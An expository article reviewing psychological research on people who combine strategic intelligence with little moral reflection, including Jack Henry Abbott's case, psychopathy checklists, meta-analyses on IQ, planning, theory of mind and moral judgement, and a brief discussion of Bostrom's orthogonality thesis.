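# Human cases of high strategic intelligence with little moral reflection

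## What does it mean to be clever without moral reflection?

Strategic intelligence is skill at reaching goals in a world of other agents: planning ahead, predicting what people will do, persuading them and deceiving them. Moral reflection means examining whether one's own aims and conduct are justified, and being ready to change them if they aren't. Some people seem to have a lot of the first and do very little of the second. Psychologists study them mostly under the headings of psychopathy, a set of traits including callousness, shallow emotion, manipulativeness and, on most measures, impulsive antisocial conduct, and Machiavellianism, a personality trait of cynicism about people and willingness to manipulate them. Historians have asked about the same combination in the educated men who organised the Holocaust, and biologists have asked whether social intelligence originally evolved for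 manipulation. The old philosophical question of whether intelligence brings morality with it underlies all this work.

Writers on the subject cite Jack Henry Abbott (1944–2002), among others. He spent nearly all his life from the age of twelve in American reform schools and prisons, and killed a fellow inmate in 1966. His later letters to the novelist Norman Mailer came out as a book in 1981. In it he wrote that he knew a whole spectrum of emotions only through words and reading. "I can imagine I feel these emotions", he wrote, but he did not feel them. The legal scholar Elina Nerantzi begins *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* (2025) with this passage and calls Abbott a diagnosed psychopath.

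The diagnosis is less certain than that. The psychologist Robert Hare quotes the same passage in *Without Conscience* (1993), but he took his material on Abbott from press reports and Abbott's own book, and he warns in his author's note that people he describes from such sources "may or may not be psychopaths".

Abbott was certainly clever, but his record is not that of a master strategist. Mailer's (1981) *Introduction to In the Belly of the Beast* describes a man who read Hegel, Marx, Russell and Quine for five and a half years in maximum security and came out with a mind unlike any Mailer had met. Abbott could also deceive, or at least describe deception well. Time's *In the Belly of the Beast* reprinted his passage on chatting and smiling with an enemy while choosing the spot on his shirt for the knife. But six weeks after his parole, which Mailer had supported, Abbott argued with a waiter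 named Richard Adan and stabbed him to death. When Adan's widow sued, Abbott acted as his own lawyer, insulted her on the witness stand and, as Hare reports, lost more than $7 million.

Abbott wasn't emotionless either. In *In the Belly of the Beast*, he describes waking in a sweat from dreams of prison while he was on the run, as terror he had long suppressed surfaced. He also moralised constantly about the wrongs of prisons, courts and whole societies. Mailer found in his letters a man obsessed with a better world and hungry for justice. Yet when asked on television whether he felt remorse for Adan, Abbott objected to the word because it implies wrongdoing, and said that if he was the one who stabbed Adan, it was an accident.

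### What "no conscience" runs together

People say that someone like Abbott has no conscience, which can refer to at least four different deficits. Moral knowledge is being able to say which acts others consider wrong, and why. Moral judgement is believing for oneself that an act is wrong. Moral motivation is being moved by that judgement to act or refrain. Moral reflection, as above, is examining one's own aims and conduct.

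Each can fail while the others work. For example, a man is selling his car to a neighbour. The gearbox slips when the engine is cold, and the neighbour hasn't asked about it.

- He may come from a place where buyers expect to find the faults themselves, and not realise that people here call his silence cheating. He lacks a piece of moral knowledge. Tell him, and he gives back part of the money.
- He may know exactly what the neighbours would say, and why, and disagree. He has thought about it and decided that a buyer who doesn't ask has accepted the risk. He would never lie in reply to a question, because he does think lying wrong. Only the judgement that his neighbours would make is missing.
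- He may agree that it is wrong, having gone over the matter honestly, and find that this makes no difference to him. He sells the car and sleeps well. His motivation has failed.
- He may mention the gearbox at once, because decent people do, and he would feel bad otherwise. But he has never asked himself why. When he takes a job at a dealership where the rule is to answer only what the customer asks, he follows the new rule with the same easy conscience.

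The man at the dealership knows the rules around him, judges by them and acts on them. Nobody would call him a psychopath, but how much harm he does depends largely on who employs him.

Dissent can look like a missing conscience to people who see only the dissenter's actions. Nerantzi contrasts the rebel with the psychopath as philosophers usually picture him. The rebel understands his society's values and rejects them for his own reasons, whereas the psychopath never grasped what matters to people. Researchers disagree about whether real psychopaths fit this picture, and some think they can tell right from wrong well enough but don't care.

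Abbott's much-quoted passage is about emotion, so it does not fit neatly under any of the four headings. It bears on his moral motivation only if feelings such as guilt and compassion supply that motivation. Nerantzi cites a good deal of research suggesting that they supply much of it, but Abbott does not make that connection himself. His remarks about Adan are better evidence of a failure of reflection, because he had the language of justice available and would not apply it to the man he had killed.

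### Four claims, and the evidence each would need

Writers use cases like Abbott's to support claims of very different strength. From the weakest to the strongest:

1. The combination is possible: a person can have high strategic intelligence and little moral reflection. One well-documented person would establish this, provided that the documents cover both halves, the skill as well as the missing reflection.
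2. The combination is common. This needs a count, in a sample that nobody selected for either trait, and a comparison with the number that chance alone would produce. Famous cases can't supply it, because they became famous for being both clever and ruthless. Prison samples can't either. Hare put the number of psychopaths in North America at 2 million or more, but that is an estimate of how many people have the disorder. How many of them are any good at strategy is a separate matter.
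3. The two capacities rest on separate mechanisms. Here researchers look for a dissociation, a case in which one mental capacity is reduced while another is preserved. A dissociation in one direction is weak evidence, though. If moral reflection simply demanded more of the same general ability than planning does, a modest shortage would knock out reflection and leave planning standing. So one also wants the reverse case, of people who reflect carefully and plan badly, and ideally an experiment that shifts one capacity without touching the other.
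4. Skill can keep growing while reflection stays shallow. A snapshot won't do for this. It takes measurements of both capacities in the same people over years of increasing skill, or at the very least a comparison across a wide range of skill that reaches the top end.

One good case is enough to show that a person can be clever without moral reflection, but it doesn't help settle the other claims. Abbott may not be the best example, since he judged so badly once he was free, but there is probably a better one.

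The claim about separate mechanisms faces a difficulty from neurology. Nerantzi retells the case of Elliot, a businessman treated by the neurologist Antonio Damasio. A brain tumour and the surgery that followed destroyed tissue in Elliot's frontal lobes and left him emotionally numb. He also could not settle on a time for a doctor's appointment, took irrational risks and had no patience for delayed rewards. If feeling and strategy were separable, he should have become a cold and efficient planner. Elliot is only one patient, and a tumour is an imprecise way to remove emotion, but anyone who thinks strategic ability survives the loss of emotion has to explain his case.

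In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends, which is close to strategic intelligence as defined above. Clever people who are indifferent to others seem to fit the thesis, so they are often used to illustrate it in arguments about AI. But the thesis is about what is logically possible, not how often clever minds will turn out indifferent to morality. Bostrom allows for some weak constraints (a very simple mind might have no room for very complex goals), and he adds in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent system a goal of one's choosing. He also describes human minds as a small,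 tight cluster in the space of possible minds, so a human example illustrates the thesis only within that cluster. Human cases are a minor part of the argument over whether the thesis is true.

### How psychologists measure the traits

The standard tool for measuring psychopathy in prisons and forensic hospitals is Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A trained rater interviews the person, reads the case files and scores 20 items. Each item gets 0 if it does not apply, 1 if it applies in part and 2 if it clearly applies, so totals range from 0 to 40.

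Researchers sort 18 of the items into two broad factors, each with two parts, as in *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study that used the German version:

| | Items |
| --- | --- |
| Factor 1, interpersonal | superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, manipulation |
| Factor 1, emotional | lack of remorse, shallow emotion, lack of empathy, failure to accept responsibility |
| Factor 2, lifestyle | proneness to boredom, impulsivity, irresponsibility, living off others, lack of realistic long-term goals |
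| Factor 2, antisocial | poor control of behaviour, early conduct problems, juvenile delinquency, breach of conditional release, varied crimes |

The two items left over are promiscuity and a string of short marriages.

The usual cut-off for calling someone a psychopath, 30, is a convention. *Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors Are Related to Character Maturity*, a study of young violent offenders in Sweden, notes a proposal to use 25 in Europe. *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance*, on a treatment programme for sexual offenders, gives 25 as a common threshold when raters work only from files. The same paper treats psychopathy as a matter of degree, which makes any threshold somewhat arbitrary.

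Factor 1 has eight items, so a person who is as charming, deceitful, cold and remorseless as the scale allows scores 16 points on it. To reach the cut-off of 30, he needs 14 more. Promiscuity and short marriages can supply at most 4 of those, so at least 10 must come from the impulsive and antisocial items of Factor 2. The controlled, calculating psychopath of popular imagination would therefore fall well short. Nerantzi says explicitly that she means this controlled type, which she calls subclinical, but much of the research that people quote about "psychopaths" describes the impulsive, antisocial type. Someone could also score zero on lack of empathy and lack of remorse and still pass 30 on the remaining items.

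One Factor 2 item counts against strategic intelligence, because raters give points for unrealistic plans. Hare describes an inmate called Jack, who had the highest possible score on the checklist. At thirty-eight, overweight and out of condition, Jack planned to become a professional swimmer on his release and retire early on the winnings. Because the PCL-R partly selects for bad planning, a group of high scorers is a poor place to look for master planners.

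Outside prisons, researchers mostly use self-report scales, on which people rate how well statements about callousness, manipulation or thrill-seeking describe them. These scales are inexpensive and suit students and online volunteers, few of whom would come near the PCL-R cut-off. But they depend on honest and self-aware answers, and lying is one of the defining traits of psychopathy. The scales also differ in content. The Psychopathic Personality Inventory includes social boldness and calm under stress, which are assets in many jobs, so researchers using it may find "psychopathy" more compatible with success than researchers using the PCL-R.

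The classic questionnaire for Machiavellianism is the Mach-IV, which the psychologists Richard Christie and Florence Geis published in 1970. Respondents mark how far they agree with each of 20 statements, some adapted from Machiavelli's own writings. One statement is that you shouldn't tell people your real reasons unless it is useful to do so. A high score indicates a cynical outlook and a willingness to manipulate people, but the questionnaire doesn't measure skill at manipulation.

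Studies then relate these scores to intelligence, income or job performance, usually with a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how closely two scores rise and fall together. Many correlations in this field are around .10, which means that one score accounts for only 1 per cent (.10 squared) of the variation in the other. If a psychopathy scale correlated at .10 with IQ, which has a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 15 points, someone one standard deviation above average in psychopathy would have an expected IQ 1.5 points above average. If both scores followed a bell curve, the person with the higher psychopathy score in a randomly chosen pair would also have the higher IQ about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the scores were unrelated. At a correlation of .30, the figure would be about 60 per cent.

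With 400 participants, a correlation of .10 just passes the usual test of statistical significance, so a paper can truthfully report a "significant" link that would be useless for judging any individual. (Noisy questionnaires also shrink correlations, so the true link may be somewhat stronger than the published figure.)

Weak correlations also leave room for many people who are both manipulative and intelligent. If the two traits were unrelated, about 10 people in every 1,000 would be in the top tenth on both. A correlation of .10 raises that to about 13, and a correlation of −.10 lowers it to about 7. In a large country, any of these rates would produce more than enough clever manipulators to account for those in the news.

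None of these instruments measures moral reflection directly. The Mach-IV comes closest, with a statement that one should act only when sure the action is morally right, but a person can agree with that without ever examining his own actions. The nearest item on the PCL-R is lack of remorse. Hare quotes the serial killer Ted Bundy saying in prison that guilt is an illusion and an unhealthy mechanism for controlling people. Bundy had a theory of guilt and had perhaps thought about it, but a rater would give him 2 points for lack of remorse whether or not he had. No item on the checklist assesses whether any argument could have changed his mind.

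## Are psychopaths good at reasoning, planning and reading people?

The idea that psychopaths are clever dates back at least to 1941, when the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley gave one of the earliest clinical descriptions of psychopathy in *The Mask of Sanity*. He listed "good intelligence" among its typical features. Michels (2021), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, argues that Cleckley mostly meant a show of intellect. Either way, Cleckley's case reports can't show whether psychopaths are brighter than other people.

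Since then, researchers have tested reasoning, planning, self-control and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel) in thousands of people with varying degrees of psychopathy. There are now enough studies for meta-analyses, which average the studies' results and give more weight to the more precise ones.

### Intelligence tests

O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, tested two opposite ideas. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that clever people are more likely to be exploitative, perhaps because their intelligence helps them avoid some of the consequences of treating others badly. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that people who can't succeed by ability turn to manipulation. The team collected 48 independent samples totalling 10,313 people, nearly all of them in the United States or Canada.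 Everyone had taken an intelligence test (or, in six studies, a college entrance test) and a measure of at least one dark triad trait. The dark triad consists of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, which psychologists study together because they overlap.

The average correlations with intelligence lay between −.05 and .03, and none differed reliably from zero. Neither hypothesis did well.

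O'Boyle and colleagues left out prisoners and psychiatric patients because the dark triad is a concept for the general population. That is reasonable, but it excludes most of the people who would pass the PCL-R cut-off. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) included them. It combined 94 studies of psychopathy and related disorders, covering 46,784 people in prisons, clinics, schools and the community. The average of its 105 correlations between psychopathy and full-scale IQ was −.07. Someone one standard deviation above average in psychopathy would therefore have an expected IQ about one point below average.

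They also broke the result down by the parts of psychopathy and by verbal and performance IQ (performance IQ covers visual and spatial problems). An asterisk marks the statistically significant correlations.

| | Full-scale IQ | Verbal IQ | Performance IQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total psychopathy | −.07* | −.12* | −.05* |
| Factor 1 | .01 | −.04 | −.03 |
| Interpersonal traits | .14* | −.03 | .05 |
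| Emotional traits | −.16* | −.18* | −.12* |
| Factor 2 | −.09* | −.16* | −.08* |
| Lifestyle traits | −.05 | −.19* | −.17* |
| Antisocial traits | −.12 | −.18* | −.20* |

Factor 1 as a whole looks unrelated to intelligence, but its parts correlate with it in opposite directions. Charming, grandiose and manipulative people had slightly higher full-scale IQs, while cold and remorseless people had slightly lower ones, contrary to the Hannibal Lecter image. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues suggest that the charming people may be the reason Cleckley thought his patients were intelligent.

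The .14 correlation between interpersonal traits and full-scale IQ deserves little weight, though. It is barely significant (p = .044), and it doesn't fit the other two numbers in its row. Full-scale IQ combines verbal and performance IQ, so a trait that correlates at −.03 with one and .05 with the other should correlate at about .01 with the whole. The most likely explanation is that each column draws on a different, small set of studies. The lifestyle row has the opposite problem, with clear negative correlations for verbal and performance IQ but almost none for full-scale IQ. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues suspect a statistical artefact there.

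Michels's meta-analysis had stricter rules for including studies. For example, studies comparing psychopaths with non-psychopaths had to set the cutoff for psychopathy at 30 on the PCL-R and keep the comparison group well below that. Across 143 studies, psychopathy had a correlation of −.075 with intelligence. The correlations for Machiavellianism and narcissism were both about .02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Factor 2 again had a small negative correlation. The interpersonal traits had none, which is another reason to doubt the .14. The similarity of the overall correlations, −.07 and −.075, is weaker confirmation than it seems because Michels drew some of his studies from the earlier meta-analyses.

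Michels asked other researchers for their raw data and received seven sets, covering 966 people with an average PCL score of 25 and an average IQ of 93. Within single sets, the correlation between PCL score and IQ was mostly around −.1. When he pooled them it became −.32, more than four times the meta-analytic figure. Michels suggests that each study covers too narrow a range of people to show the full relationship. But pooling can also inflate a correlation. If one prison sample scores higher on the checklist and lower on IQ than a sample from somewhere else, the difference between the samples strengthens the pooled correlation, even if the correlation within each is weak. Michels puts more trust in the meta-analysis because it includes far more studies, and that seems right. Still, the raw data don't suggest that the true correlation is positive. He also checked for a curved relationship,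 which would appear if IQ rose again among the most psychopathic people, but curves fitted hardly better than a straight line.

### Perhaps the clever ones don't get caught

One objection to this evidence is that researchers mostly find psychopaths in prison. If intelligent psychopaths stay out of prison, the samples miss the people who fit the popular image.

For Factor 2 and performance IQ, Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation of −.24 in clinical samples, −.13 in prisons and similar institutions and .03 in the community. The disadvantage fades outside institutions but doesn't become an advantage. O'Boyle and colleagues, who looked only outside institutions, found no advantage either. For total psychopathy and full-scale IQ, the type of sample made no significant difference.

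Community studies contain so few people with extreme scores that a small group of brilliant, extremely psychopathic people could exist in the general population without changing these averages. But the evidence does rule out the claim that psychopathic traits generally come with high intelligence, in or out of prison.

The weak negative link between psychopathy and IQ (−.07) probably has more to do with antisocial behaviour than with callousness or charm. IQ correlated at −.13 with antisocial personality disorder, a psychiatric diagnosis based largely on a history of rule-breaking and harm, and at −.11 with conduct disorder, its counterpart in young people. These correlations aren't reliably different from −.07, but they make it unlikely that something specific to the psychopathic mind explains the link.

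### Planning and self-control

In an IQ test, people solve problems that someone else has set, in a quiet room. Strategic intelligence also requires forming a plan, keeping it in mind, changing it when it fails and holding back impulses that would spoil it. Psychologists call these abilities executive functions. In *Executive functions in psychopathy*, Burghart, Schmidt and Mier (2024) pooled 50 studies of these functions, covering 5,694 people from 12 countries.

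A typical planning test is the Tower of London. The person sees coloured balls on pegs and has to rearrange them into a target pattern in as few moves as possible, which requires thinking several moves ahead. Other tests use mazes. Inhibition tests measure whether people can suppress an automatic response, shifting tests whether they notice that a rule has changed, and working-memory tests whether they can, for example, repeat a string of digits backwards. Burghart and colleagues kept to tests without emotional content, rewards or punishments. (One theory of psychopathy concerns what happens to attention when a reward is in sight, so these tests don't bear on it.)

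The results are in standard deviations, with negative numbers for worse performance. An asterisk again marks statistical significance.

| | Psychopathy overall | Interpersonal and emotional traits | Lifestyle and antisocial traits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | −0.50* | −0.12 | −0.44* |
| Inhibition | −0.20* | −0.07 | −0.23* |
| Shifting | −0.12 | 0.15* | −0.06 |
| Working memory | −0.13 | 0.02 | −0.24* |
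| All tests together | −0.23* | −0.06 | −0.25* |

The deficit is largest in planning. With a difference of 0.50, a randomly chosen person from the psychopathic group would do better than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 36 per cent of the time. Burghart and colleagues think the real deficit is smaller, because the pattern of results suggests that small studies that found no deficit often went unpublished. They describe the impairments in general as small and deny that poor executive function is a key feature of psychopathy.

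Their main conclusion is that the deficits are linked to the impulsive and antisocial traits of psychopathy. If so, a person who is charming, deceitful and cold but not impulsive could plan about as well as other people, which would support a modest version of the popular image of the psychopath.

The separation is less clear on the PCL-R and its relatives. When Burghart and colleagues analysed those instruments alone, Factor 1 was associated with a planning deficit of 0.39 and Factor 2 with one of 0.52. These figures come from only three studies, so they are rough. But much of the clean split in the table comes from self-report scales that, like the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, count boldness as part of psychopathy. On those scales, bold people planned about as well as others (0.09) and had better working memory (0.27), while disinhibited people did badly on both. Researchers disagree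 about whether boldness is part of psychopathy. If it isn't, there is much less evidence here for the controlled, well-organised psychopath.

The measures of planning also vary in quality. In the largest sample with any planning measure, 501 people from the community rated their own everyday behaviour instead of solving puzzles. People who describe themselves as impulsive on one questionnaire will tend to describe themselves as bad planners on the next, which is weak evidence of how they would do on a planning puzzle such as the Tower of London.

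*Psychopathy and response inhibition* (Gillespie, Lee and colleagues, 2022) is a separate analysis of self-control that pooled 17 studies with 1,394 people. Each study used one of two tasks. In the go/no-go task, people press a button for a common signal until the response becomes a habit, and must hold still when a rare signal appears. In the stop-signal task, the order to stop arrives just after the signal to press, so people must cancel a movement they have already begun. Higher psychopathy was associated with worse performance (r = −.143, 95% confidence interval −.250 to −.034), a deficit of about 0.29 in the units of the table above.

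The correlation didn't differ reliably between criminal and non-criminal samples or between the dimensions of psychopathy, whereas Burghart and colleagues found worse inhibition only for the lifestyle and antisocial dimensions. The disagreement is hard to settle with such small effects and so few studies. Either way, the deficit is slight, and Gillespie and colleagues question whether poor response inhibition should count as a central feature of psychopathy.

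### Life plans

The laboratory deficits seem far too mild to explain the lives that clinicians describe. Cleckley's list of typical features also includes a "failure to follow any life plan". People who cite him for the clever psychopath tend to leave this out. The PCL-R has a similar item on realistic long-term goals, which Hare's would-be swimmer Jack illustrates.

Because of that item, the bad planning that clinicians see is partly built into the diagnosis. The puzzle results don't have this problem, because the PCL-R doesn't score puzzle performance. People with high PCL-R scores still did somewhat worse at the Tower of London.

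Psychopaths' lives may go worse than their mild test impairments suggest partly because of what the tests leave out. A tower puzzle lasts a few minutes and has a clear goal and no tempting alternative, whereas a career requires people to keep the same goals for years and repeatedly choose dull options over exciting ones. Gillespie and colleagues point to evidence that different kinds of impulsivity, such as failing to stop a response and preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, are largely uncorrelated. A person could do well on a test of stopping a response and still walk out of every job he gets. So an ordinary score on the laboratory tests doesn't show that someone can pursue a strategy for years, and the case files of people who pass the PCL-R cut-off often show that they can't.

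### Reading other people

A poor long-term planner might still be a good manipulator if he could read people well, and many accounts of psychopathy assume that psychopaths can. One well-known view is that they are weak at affective theory of mind (working out what others feel) but fairly good at cognitive theory of mind (working out what others think and intend). That would suit a con artist, who needs to know what his victim believes but not to share the victim's distress.

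*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies with 7,463 people. Every study used tasks with right and wrong answers, so people couldn't score well just by claiming to be good judges of character. In a faux pas task, people read a short story and must spot that a character has said something hurtful without realising it. In Reading the Mind in the Eyes, they see a photograph of someone's eyes and choose the word that describes that person's state of mind. Other tasks use film scenes, or stories in which a character believes something false.

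People with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse. The correlation was −.126, which means that in a random pair, the more psychopathic person would be the better mind-reader about 46 per cent of the time. Song and colleagues then divided the tasks in several ways:

| | Correlation with psychopathic traits |
| --- | --- |
| Thoughts and intentions (cognitive) | −.146 |
| Feelings (affective) | −.118 |
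| Reading the Mind in the Eyes | −.134 |
| All other tasks | −.122 |
| Tasks that meet a strict definition of theory of mind | −.112 |
| Tasks that don't | −.135 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The strict definition includes only tasks that require people to represent a mental state and keep it apart from their own. This matters because some popular tasks may measure something simpler. For example, a person might pass the eyes task by matching words to expressions, without thinking about anyone's point of view. The deficit was much the same on tasks that met the definition as on those that didn't.

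Psychopaths' estimated deficit is slightly larger for reading thoughts than for reading feelings. This comparison is the one that counts against the con-artist picture, because if psychopaths could still tell what others think but not what they feel, their deficit for thoughts should be close to zero. The two estimates are too imprecise to show that psychopaths are worse at reading thoughts than feelings, but they provide no evidence of a preserved talent for reading intentions.

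The interpersonal and emotional traits were associated with a slightly larger deficit than the impulsive and antisocial ones. The difference was tiny (−.130 against −.112) but statistically significant. Problems with executive functions were mostly associated with the impulsive traits, so a charming, cold person could conceivably escape them. The deficit here also appears in charming, cold people, which further undermines the popular image of psychopaths.

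The deficit is still small. For comparison, Song and colleagues cite earlier meta-analyses that found correlations of about .5 for schizophrenia and .21 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Most psychopathic people understand others about as well as everyone else does. Small effects are easy to miss. Song and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 388 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of this size, and that the typical study in their set had a chance of about 22 per cent. If a study of forty prisoners found no significant difference, that would be weak evidence that psychopaths understand others normally.

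A low score on these tasks doesn't prove inability. Test-takers gain nothing by answering correctly, so someone who sees no point in a story about an awkward remark at a party may not try very hard, and might do much better with money at stake. But these 42 studies don't provide the evidence of high performance needed to show that psychopaths are exceptionally good at reading people.

Song and colleagues suggest that people with poor or ordinary insight may manipulate others by relying on assumptions about what their targets think, or by using shallow flattery and deception without really understanding them. They add, only as anecdote, that the flattery can look exaggerated and insincere. Persistence probably helps too. A man who feels no embarrassment at being found out can tell the same story to twenty people, and he needs only one of them to believe it. The person who does will think the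 man is very good at reading people.

Michels argues that nobody has convincingly shown that people who score high on the dark triad are effective at manipulating others. He therefore rejects the question of how they do it without being cleverer than average.

### How many brilliant psychopaths are there?

A rough calculation suggests how many exceptions these averages allow. Hare estimates that about 1 per cent of the general population are psychopaths. (Song and colleagues also cite an estimate of 4.5 per cent.) About 2.3 per cent of adults have an IQ above 130. If psychopathic traits and IQ were independent, about 230 in every million adults would have an IQ above 130 and also be among the 1 per cent with the most psychopathic traits.

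If the correlation is −.07 and the two scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, which means that each forms a bell curve and the relationship between them is a straight line all the way to the extremes, the average IQ of the psychopathic group drops by less than 3 points, to about 97. The share of the group with an IQ above 130 falls proportionally more, from 2.3 to 1.4 per cent. That leaves about 142 people per million, or 62 per cent of the number expected if the two scores were unrelated.

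The estimate depends heavily on the correlation. The −.32 from Michels's raw data would give about 13 per million. Counting only the interpersonal traits and using the .14 correlation would give about 500, more than double the chance figure. Neither is a good guide to the general population, because the lower number comes from samples full of offenders and the higher one from a result that is inconsistent with related results. The assumption about the extremes is also untested, since no study has enough people at the extremes.

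Still, at 142 per million, a country with 50 million adults would have about 7,100 highly intelligent psychopaths. They are apparently somewhat rarer than they would be if intelligence and psychopathy were unrelated. That counts against the claim that the two go together, but it does not support the idea that high intelligence prevents psychopathy.

The typical diagnosed psychopath is a poor strategist. He has an IQ around or a little below average, plans somewhat badly in the laboratory and much worse in life, and has no special insight into other people. Even an IQ above 130 doesn't make someone a strategist, and the impulsive and antisocial traits needed to reach the PCL-R cut-off are the ones most clearly linked to poor planning. People with the charm and coldness but little of the recklessness are more likely to be long-range schemers, and most of them would never get the diagnosis.

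## Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Psychopaths break moral rules more often than other people do, and one possible reason is that they can't tell what is wrong. Some philosophers and legal scholars believe this and argue that courts should blame psychopaths less or even let them plead insanity. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested the idea by asking offenders, students and online volunteers to judge imaginary acts. Most of the tests are meant to measure moral knowledge (what others count as wrong) or moral judgement (what one believes is wrong oneself). Much of the disagreement over the results arises because it is hard to measure one without the other.

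### Pyjamas in a restaurant

The philosopher Neil Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame* (2013) that by the age of three, children think talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but hitting someone would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Psychologists call talking in class a conventional transgression and hitting a moral one. In the moral/conventional task, people hear about several transgressions and say whether each would still be wrong if nobody in authority forbade it, how serious it is, and why. For adults, the examples might be wearing pyjamas to a restaurant and hitting the waiter.

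The psychologist James Blair used this task in *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995). *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* notes that his subjects were psychiatric patients in the legal category of Psychopathic Disorder. He compared ten who were psychopaths by Hare's checklist with ten who weren't. He expected the psychopaths to say that hitting, like talking in class, is fine once the rule against it is lifted. Instead, they tended to say that every transgression was wrong no matter who permitted it. They also mentioned the victim's suffering less often than the other patients did when they explained why an act was wrong.

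Blair still concluded that psychopaths don't grasp the distinction. He explained the unexpected direction of the result by noting that his subjects were locked up and wanted to get out, so they had a reason to show how seriously they now took all rules. That is plausible, but it weakens the experiment, because a man who is trying to look reformed will call everything wrong whether or not he can tell a breach of convention from assault. The lack of references to victims is harder to explain this way, since mentioning them would help him look reformed, but this difference was between two groups of ten.

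In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl gave 109 imprisoned offenders a list of transgressions and asked them which were wrong even without a rule against them. They told the offenders that exactly half were, so that nobody could look good by condemning everything. The offenders' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they sorted the list, but their IQs did. The researchers concluded only that there isn't enough evidence to say psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

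Levy thinks even this goes too far, because the new instructions changed the question. Blair asked his subjects what they themselves thought. In the new version, the experimenter announced that half the acts were wrong regardless of the rules, so the task became guessing which acts other people would put in that half. An anthropologist can do that for a culture whose morality she rejects. The announcement also made the task easier by telling people how many acts belonged in each group. Levy also points out that, although the total psychopathy score made no difference, offenders with more of the emotional traits sorted the list somewhat worse.

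So the forced-choice version provides fairly good evidence that psychopaths have moral knowledge, but little evidence about their moral judgement. In Blair's version, participants gave moral judgements, but they had reasons not to answer honestly.

The task is also a doubtful test of morality in general. It assumes that moral rules are serious, protect victims and can't be waived, but Levy gives examples that have only some of these features. Pinching someone hurts them, but is less serious than parking across a motorway entrance at rush hour. Boxers waive their right not to be punched. Someone could sort such cases differently from the experimenter and still know a great deal about right and wrong.

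### Would you push him?

Other researchers use sacrificial dilemmas, which describe a chance to save several people by harming one. In an impersonal dilemma, the harm happens at a distance, as when you flip a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In a personal dilemma, you have to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Most people find pushing him much less acceptable, though the number of deaths is the same. If horror at the push explains the difference, people who don't feel it should be more willing to push him.

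In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave 21 of these dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital, 23 other offenders there and 35 men without convictions. All three groups said yes to impersonal harm more often than to personal harm, and the groups didn't differ significantly. A test that raised everyone else's stress hormone levels hadn't raised the psychopaths', which suggests that they were less emotional.

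This study is too small to prove that psychopaths have normal moral understanding, though people often cite it as proof. With groups of 14 and 35, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which would be very large in this field. On four of the dilemmas about harming one person to benefit others, the psychopaths said yes 20 to 40 percentage points more often. The reported psychopathy scores are also inconsistent. Cima and colleagues put men in the psychopathic group if they scored at least 26 on the PCL-R, and give the group's average as 27.08 with a standard deviation of 8.61. If everyone had scored at least 26, the standard deviation could not have been above 4. Either the table contains an error or some men in the group scored well below the cut-off.

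The wording of the question also matters. Cima and colleagues asked "Would you do it?", which is about what a person would choose. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013), by Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 102 students answered that question and also said whether the act was acceptable. Students with more psychopathic traits gave different answers about what they would do, but not about what was acceptable. This fits the idea of people who know an act is wrong and do it anyway. It also makes the Dutch result more puzzling, because Cima and colleagues asked the question on which a difference should have appeared.

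### What the studies show on average

The largest summary of this research also includes tests of moral reasoning based on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. Kohlberg thought people start at a preconventional stage, where they reason about punishment and their own interests. They then move to a conventional stage, where they look to others' intentions and to authority, and finally to a postconventional stage, where they appeal to universal principles such as human rights. A person's stage depends on the reasons they give for a decision, not on the decision itself.

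In the most common of these tests, the Defining Issues Test, people read stories such as one about a man who could steal a drug to save his dying wife. They then rank a list of prewritten reasons for and against stealing it. Someone who ranks the value of human life first scores higher than someone who ranks the risk of prison first, whether or not they think he should steal the drug.

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. A positive correlation means that people with more psychopathic traits gave less typical or less advanced answers. An asterisk marks statistical significance.

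| | Correlation with psychopathy |
| --- | --- |
| All tests | .14* |
| Sacrificial dilemmas (moral decision-making) | .16* |
| Kohlberg's tests (moral reasoning) | .10 |
| Published studies | .18* |
| Unpublished studies | .03 |

At a correlation of .14, the more psychopathic person in a random pair would give the less typical answers about 54 per cent of the time. That is very far from the old description of psychopaths as "moral monsters". Even the .14 may be too high, because the unpublished studies found so little, although the gap between published and unpublished studies narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06). The correlation of .10 for moral reasoning is described as significant in the abstract, but its p-value in the results section is .11, which is not significant.

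The .16 correlation for dilemmas is also an imperfect measure of moral failure. Marshall and colleagues followed the usual practice of counting a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as the psychopathic answer, but many utilitarian philosophers would count it as the right one. The correlation was no larger for personal dilemmas (.06) than for impersonal ones (.09), although a lack of horror should matter most in the personal ones.

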